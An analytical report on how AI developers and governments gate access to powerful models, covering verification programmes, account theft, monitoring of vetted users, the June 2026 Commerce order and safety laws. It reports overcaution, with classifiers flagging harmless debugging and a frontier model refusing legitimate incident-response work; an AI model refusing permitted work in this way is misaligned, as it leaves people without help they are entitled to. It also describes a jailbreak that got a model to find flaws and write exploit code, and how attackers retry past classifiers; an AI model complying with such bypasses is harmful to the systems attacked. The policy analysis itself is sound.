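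Suppose a university laboratory studies how a bat virus enters human cells, as a first step towards a vaccine. A professor runs it with two postdoctoral researchers and a doctoral student. Fable 5.2 keeps sending their questions to a weaker model, so they decide to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's cyber programme wouldn't help them, because it doesn't change the biology safeguards. OpenAI's life-science programme would require the university to have a service agreement. The professor therefore chooses the Life Sciences Verification Program. Some of the steps below assume that this programme works like Anthropic's cyber programme, which Anthropic has explained in much more detail.

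The application has to come from the account the laboratory will use. Approval for a personal subscription doesn't carry over to the university's account, or the reverse. If the university has an account, only one of its owners or administrators can apply, so the professor may have to persuade a central IT office with no expertise in virology to submit the application.

The professor then verifies their identity with a passport or another government document, and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept employee badges or student cards. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example during an appeal. The check confirms that the professor is a real person with that name, but not that they are a virologist or trustworthy.

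The laboratory then has to prove its purpose. It might submit published papers, a grant and an approval from the university's biosafety committee, which reviews experiments with dangerous organisms. Anthropic advises cyber applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A well-published professor can meet that standard easily, but someone who recently opened a laboratory may have little to link to.

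Anthropic doesn't seem to have set a target for biology decisions, so the laboratory can't plan around one. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains that, after approval, an administrator must assign the program to a workspace before the new access takes effect. A workspace is a separate area of the organisation's account with its own members. The administrator creates one for the four researchers, and everybody else at the university keeps the ordinary safeguards.

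The researchers can now ask Mythos 5.2 about viral entry. If the student asks it to write an exploit, the cyber classifiers should still intervene. The laboratory must also protect its four accounts from theft, because they are now worth stealing.

### Stolen accounts

Someone who steals a verified member's account also gets its looser restrictions, so both companies have made accounts harder to steal. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individual members would need a physical key from September 1, and OpenAI later listed October 1 as the deadline for existing members. The secret stored on the key never leaves it, so a thief can't copy it or trick the owner into typing it on a fake website.

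Anthropic requires its cyber members to replace their API keys at least every seven days. The activist who attacked European political parties used stolen keys for a month, and weekly replacement would have forced the activist to find new ones. An attacker who needs only three hours could still finish before a key is replaced. From December 15, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys, even for Defense Access. It recommends a system in which software proves its identity each time with a short-lived credential.

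None of this protects a member whose computer is already infected, because malware can use a session after the owner has logged in. For Specialized Access, Anthropic therefore also requires managed devices with malware protection. But applicants attest to most of these controls themselves, and a careless company may not do everything it promises.

Limits on the number of users reduce the risk as well. If each account had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be

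1 − 0.99^75 ≈ 53% for a team of 75

1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 22% for a team of 25

### Dishonest members

An identity check can confirm a person's name and job but not their intentions. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorised access to anthrax, had mailed the spores that killed five people in 2001. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove this. Ivins would probably have passed any check that Anthropic or OpenAI now runs.

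Expertise makes this problem worse, because the people best able to misuse biological advice also have the best credentials. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. These cases show that a developer can't treat a scientific career as proof of good intentions. None involved Fable or Mythos, so they aren't evidence that members of the Mythos programme have abused their access.

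Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher cyber tiers and can withdraw access at any time. Once it has granted access, it relies on monitoring. Verified users are harder to monitor than the public because writing ten exploits in a week is suspicious for an anonymous customer but routine work for a penetration tester.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026), a paper on access to biological AI, suggests comparing what members do with what they said they would do. The idea comes from banks, which verify customers when they open an account and then watch for transactions that don't fit. If the virology laboratory said it was studying how a virus enters cells and then spent a week on how long the virus survives in air, a reviewer would have a reason to ask why. Research often changes direction, so there may be a good answer, and a developer that treats every change as a threat will annoy its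 most inventive members.

Neither company appears to have published how many verified users it has caught misusing a model. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the checks work or misuse has gone unnoticed.

### Comparison with checks on pathogens and DNA

The same paper proposes that research institutions vouch for their own scientists and accept responsibility for vetting them. A university's biosafety officer knows whether the virology laboratory exists, what it keeps in its freezers and whether it follows the rules. Persona can't learn any of this from a passport. The paper also proposes automatically screening the genetic or protein sequences a model produces by comparing them with known dangerous ones and predicting their functions.

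American laboratories already have to register with the government to hold certain dangerous pathogens. An older version of APHIS/CDC's *Application for Laboratory Registration* requires the laboratory to name the type of pathogen or toxin and apply through a designated Responsible Official. Anthropic's cyber programme is similar in some ways, since it approves an organisation for a particular kind of work and makes an administrator responsible for who gets access. The resemblance is limited because officials can inspect a laboratory's freezer, but a member of the programme can copy an AI model's answer and send it to anyone.

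Someone who misuses biological advice still has to make a physical organism, so a company that sells synthetic DNA may have another chance to stop them by checking the order. Gounder warns that American DNA screening rules also have gaps, so an AI developer can't assume that a supplier will catch an attacker whom the developer's checks missed.

### Delays and exclusions

Anthropic aims to review Defense Access applications in two days, which is quick if it meets that target. It says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, but doesn't say how much longer. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier can use that while waiting. A company in the middle of a break-in can't wait even two days, so it would have to apply before it needs the model.

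Applicants to OpenAI's programme have complained on its forum about checks that fail without explanation. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes being rejected after passing the identity check, although Anthropic had verified the same person at once. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter, reports an identity check that kept failing and restarting. *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* is from a user who lost access when a paid plan lapsed and couldn't regain it after buying a new one. People rarely write to a forum about an application that went smoothly, so these posts are weak evidence of how common such failures are.

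OpenAI's support staff can't override a rejection or explain the checks behind it. These limits protect the programme from attackers who might talk an employee into approving them, or learn from each refusal how to improve a false identity. But they also leave honest applicants with little recourse when the software is wrong. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue members and apologised, but they had to apply again with no guarantee of success.

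Independent researchers can get Anthropic's Defense Access, but not the higher tiers. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a professional accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. If it has neither, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A consultant who works alone may be as skilled as anyone at a large firm and still fail the two-tester requirement. Institutional vouching would make this worse for independent researchers, who have no institution to vouch for them.

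Exclusion by country is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a hospital in an excluded country faces the same ransomware gangs as one in Ohio. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, though it was working with the government to add partners abroad. No nationality requirement appears in the October rules for the cyber programme. Daybreak is still unavailable in some regions.

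Anthropic says most people don't need special access. Its public models can review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1, its restricted model, in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's software and suggests repairs for a person to review. This lets a small company use some of the model's abilities, but not on somebody else's network. Claude Security doesn't help independent penetration testers, whose work is to attack systems, or virologists, for whom Anthropic has announced no equivalent.

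## Conditions set by developers and governments

Until June 2026, American developers mostly decided for themselves what safeguards a new model needed before anyone outside the company could use it. That month, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release.

### Release thresholds

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a framework with the same basic design. The company describes dangerous abilities in advance and tests new models for them. If a model has one of these abilities, the company promises not to release it without suitable safeguards.

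When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to red-team the safeguards, show that it could fix jailbreaks quickly, and keep checking how well the safeguards worked in use. Monitoring was therefore a condition of release at Anthropic a year before Fable 5. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate the measures it would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

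Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its researchers set an earlier alert level for each one to give themselves time to prepare. Once a model reaches a threshold, staff write a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body inside the company has to approve this case before general release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets three tiers of ability for each of hacking, weapons and loss of control. A model in the second hacking tier could, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. One in the third could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level. It treats its test results as the minimum a model can do, because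 users may later find ways to get more out of it. It has treated some models as past a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they were. Staff must record why they consider the risk acceptable and what could undermine that judgement. For political manipulation, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

These frameworks commit the companies to a process more than to a result. None of the three appears to set a maximum for how often attacks may get past the safeguards, so each company's own reviewers decide whether a risk is acceptable. Two developers could reach similar thresholds in the same month and release models with very different classifiers.

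### The November pause

Anthropic adopted a stricter condition on November 30, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would not release new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improved. Fable 5.2, which was already on sale, stayed available. Amodei also delayed the main training of the next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that the company could work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

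In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters it knew were too broad, arguing that waiting would keep the model from everyone. Five months later it chose to wait, but the pause applies only to Anthropic. If another developer releases a stronger model in the meantime, the public's safety depends on that developer's filters.

### The June 12 order

The US government's intervention in June began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

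At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreign employees in its own American offices. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

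Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, who were formally still allowed to use them.

Access returned in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick wrote again to exempt certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the exemption covered more than 100 American institutions. The letter didn't mention Fable 5. That version had more safeguards than Mythos 5, but it stayed offline because anyone could use it, not just users the government had approved. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June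 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How serious the bypass was

Accounts of the Amazon report differ. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, cites press reports that the bypass gave access to Fable 5's full hacking ability, including finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic said on June 12 that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, all already known.

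Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

If those tests were sound, the demonstration itself gave attackers nothing new. The tests are weaker evidence about whether the technique could help attackers elsewhere. A request to fix flaws in code looks much the same whether the code is a simple exercise or a hospital's booking system. A wording that gets past the classifier for the exercise might therefore also work for the booking system, where perhaps only a model as strong as Mythos 5 could find the flaw. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to such a model, but it was assessing its own product, and neither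 Amazon nor the government appears to have published the report.

To settle the matter, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. This lack of detail matters more than the block rate, because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

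The 99% also applies only to the technique in the report. It doesn't indicate how the classifier would do against a different one.

Anthropic acknowledged that, after the change, the classifier flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Programmers routinely ask models to find and fix faults in code, so a classifier trained to block one version of that request was bound to flag harmless ones too.

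The security benefit was smaller than the percentage suggests, because flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could also find the flaws in the Amazon report. The new classifier could reduce danger only where Fable 5 would have found a flaw that Opus 4.8 couldn't.

Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own assessment, so this account of its view comes from the company it was testing.

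### What the letters required and what Anthropic offered

Anthropic announced many measures on the day Lutnick lifted the controls, but not all of them were government conditions. The table shows which ones were.

| Source | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Lutnick's letter of June 12 | Anthropic must get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model |
| Lutnick's letter of June 26 | Approved partners may use Mythos 5 without a licence; Anthropic has committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" and releases |
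| Lutnick's letter of June 30 | No licence needed; Anthropic has agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity |
| Anthropic's announcement of June 30 | The new classifier; early government access to important new models and their safeguards; staff and computing power for joint research; advance copies of threat reports; a team watching for jailbreak reports around the clock |

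None of the passages that journalists and lawyers have quoted from the letters mentions round-the-clock monitoring. The phrase comes from Anthropic's announcement, where it refers only to the team that watches for jailbreak reports. The quoted passages don't mention the 30-day storage rule either, and Anthropic had adopted that rule before the order. (Lutnick does use the term "Covered Models" in the June 26 letter, but apparently only as a name for the two models under control.)

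The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes Lutnick on Anthropic's promise to detect security risks proactively, which is the closest thing to a monitoring requirement. Anthropic could keep that promise with classifiers, traffic analysis, red-teaming or a combination of these. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed, so an unpublished understanding may require more.

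Lutnick also reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal. Anthropic's promises are formally voluntary, but this threat gives it a strong reason to keep them and to interpret them as broadly as officials do.

### The government's reasons

Officials have explained the order in several ways. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's June 12 letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. He didn't explain why officials thought so. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributes the order to concern that a group linked to China had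 gained access to Mythos. That would be a separate problem from the one in the Amazon report, and a better classifier on Fable 5 wouldn't fix it.

In July, Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, about the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said. He said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and when asked who had done the evaluation, he cited CAISI.

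CAISI's researchers later praised the original safeguards, which is puzzling if CAISI's assessment led to the order. Both judgements could be right, since a strong safeguard may still have one serious flaw. The government hasn't published the evidence, so nobody outside it can tell whether they are.

Urgent action could be justified without that evidence, though. Anyone who got fully past Fable 5's classifiers would in effect have access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic trusted only to vetted partners. An official who hears on a Friday that someone has bypassed the classifiers can't yet know how broadly the technique works, and can't take back an exploit the model has already written. Pausing public access for a few days to find out would have been reasonable even if the bypass turned out to be trivial.

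That argument gets weaker with time, because testers can rerun the report's prompts on other models fairly quickly, and Fable 5 was offline for 18 days. It also doesn't explain why the order depended on nationality. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly, an American ransomware gang could have kept using the jailbreak, while a Canadian accountant couldn't have used Fable 5 for ordinary work. The distinction came from export law, which was the tool available to Commerce, and had little to do with who might misuse the model.

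### Objections from security experts and Congress

Many cybersecurity professionals thought the order made computer networks less safe. Kachwala's *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* reported on June 15 that security leaders at firms including Nvidia and Adobe had asked the administration to reverse it. They called the ban "dangerous" in an open letter, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026). Spencer Fane counts more than 80 signatories, while Stan's *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (2026) refers to over 100 experts.

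Their objection is strongest for Mythos 5. Only approved partners could use it, and they used it for defence, so the suspension took a tool away from defenders but not from attackers, unless an attacker had stolen access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the suspension also cut off defenders in allied countries. The balance is less clear for Fable 5 because attackers could sign up too.

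Anthropic objected mainly to the standard. It argued that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so recalling a model over one such jailbreak would set a rule that halts all new frontier releases. Red-teaming results support the claim about vulnerability, since nobody has shown a classifier that stops every attack. But officials never said that one narrow jailbreak was always enough to justify a recall. They may have considered a bypass intolerable only on a model as capable as this one, or had other information. The letter set no criteria for Anthropic to meet, so the company had to guess what would satisfy them.

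In a letter dated June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In an August 3 letter, five senators accepted that the security concerns might be real, but asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a flaw the developer can repair, or from an ability too dangerous to release (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). An agreed severity scale for jailbreaks would help to answer that, but it is still a proposal.

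The senators also worried about overcorrection. They described a company that OpenAI's models had broken into during a test. The company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because an American frontier model refused too much of the work. A developer that fears another sudden order has reason to widen its safety margin further, since officials can punish it for a missed attack but are unlikely to punish it for a false alarm. Some customers will then move to models with weaker safeguards or none.

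Some critics doubted that security was the real motive for the June order. In February, the War Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had banned government employees from using Anthropic's technology and labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports one critic's suspicion that the order continued this feud. The evidence is circumstantial. Within two weeks, OpenAI also had to limit a release, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. However, OpenAI received only a request, whereas the order to Anthropic was backed by criminal penalties.

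Anthropic doesn't dispute that governments should have this kind of power. In an essay published the same month, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, but with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. Rozenshtein wrote that a "standardless export letter" was presumably not what Amodei had in mind.

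### Whether access is an export

The order also rests on uncertain law. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users receive answers to their prompts, never the model's weights or code.

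Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the export bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which implies that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled version. Engineers can sometimes do that with a lot of work, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version as an export. If the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't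 make that an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

Rozenshtein has also suggested that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That might cover an answer explaining an advanced exploit, but it wouldn't cover a recipe. Lutnick's letter, however, restricted the models themselves.

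The rule Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to every foreigner. A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on that argument.

Kessler told Congress that issuing such a letter didn't require the review by other departments that licence applications go through. This lets officials act quickly in an emergency, but fewer people check the facts first. Mayer Brown describes a more predictable longer-term alternative. Once officials know which technical characteristics worry them, they could publish a control that covers every developer's models.

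### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that was supposed to make cooperation voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. It also sets no standard for classifiers or monitoring, and its test covers hacking but not biology.

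On June 26, the day some Mythos users regained access, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this and that it had told officials about the partners' participation. Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) describes the partners as government-approved customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

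Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. No law had required OpenAI to wait those 12 days, but it had just seen its closest rival lose its two best models overnight. About a week later, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. That fits the summer of 2026, when two leading developers could not offer their best models to the public until officials agreed. The think tank, which opposes the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with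 mandatory disclosure and court review.

The arrangement lacks the published requirements and right of appeal that make an ordinary licensing system tolerable for companies. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. Advocacy groups asked Trump to do so in a letter dated September 9 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

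### The White House Accord

On September 29, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. On December 3, Reuters reported the first deadlines (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

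The companies are thus supposed to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Still, an auditor with access to a company's records could work out the error rates and response times that the companies leave out of their own accounts of their monitoring. The public would benefit only if somebody published those figures. A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the president but doesn't break the law, though that may not reassure executives after June.

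### State and European law

Binding laws also apply, mainly in California and the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

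The act lets developers choose their own safeguards, and a jailbreak alone wouldn't normally count as a critical incident. The act's main effect is to make a company's published promises legally binding until the company changes them. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

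The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, test their models against attacks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Signatories commit to releasing a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, and to restricting or withdrawing it if those risks become unacceptable. The code suggests safeguards such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs and giving access in stages. It also calls for monitoring after release, with a first report due within two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance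 Framework* to meet both California's requirement and the EU's.

| Rule | Effect on safeguards and monitoring | Binding on developers in December 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies' own frameworks | Safeguards before release above a threshold | Not by themselves, but California can enforce what large developers publish |
| Executive order of June 2 | Early government access to models | No |
| Commerce licence letters | Can stop access for foreigners, and in practice for everyone | Anthropic's is withdrawn; a new one would bind unless a court blocked it |
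| White House Accord | Safety teams and outside audits | No |
| California's act | Published framework and incident reports | Yes |
| New York's act | Similar to California's | Not until January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Risk reduction, testing and incident reports | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Filters, staged access and monitoring after release | No, but signatories use it to show that they obey the AI Act |

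If a large developer switched off its hacking classifiers to stop losing customers to false alarms, no federal statute would require it to switch them back on, although the Commerce Department might send another letter. California could seek a penalty if the developer's published framework had promised the classifiers, but the developer could avoid this by revising the framework first and explaining why. The European Commission could demand evidence that the risk was still acceptable without the classifiers, and could fine a developer that had none. A developer that kept its classifiers but set them to block much less would be harder to catch, because none of these rules sets a threshold.
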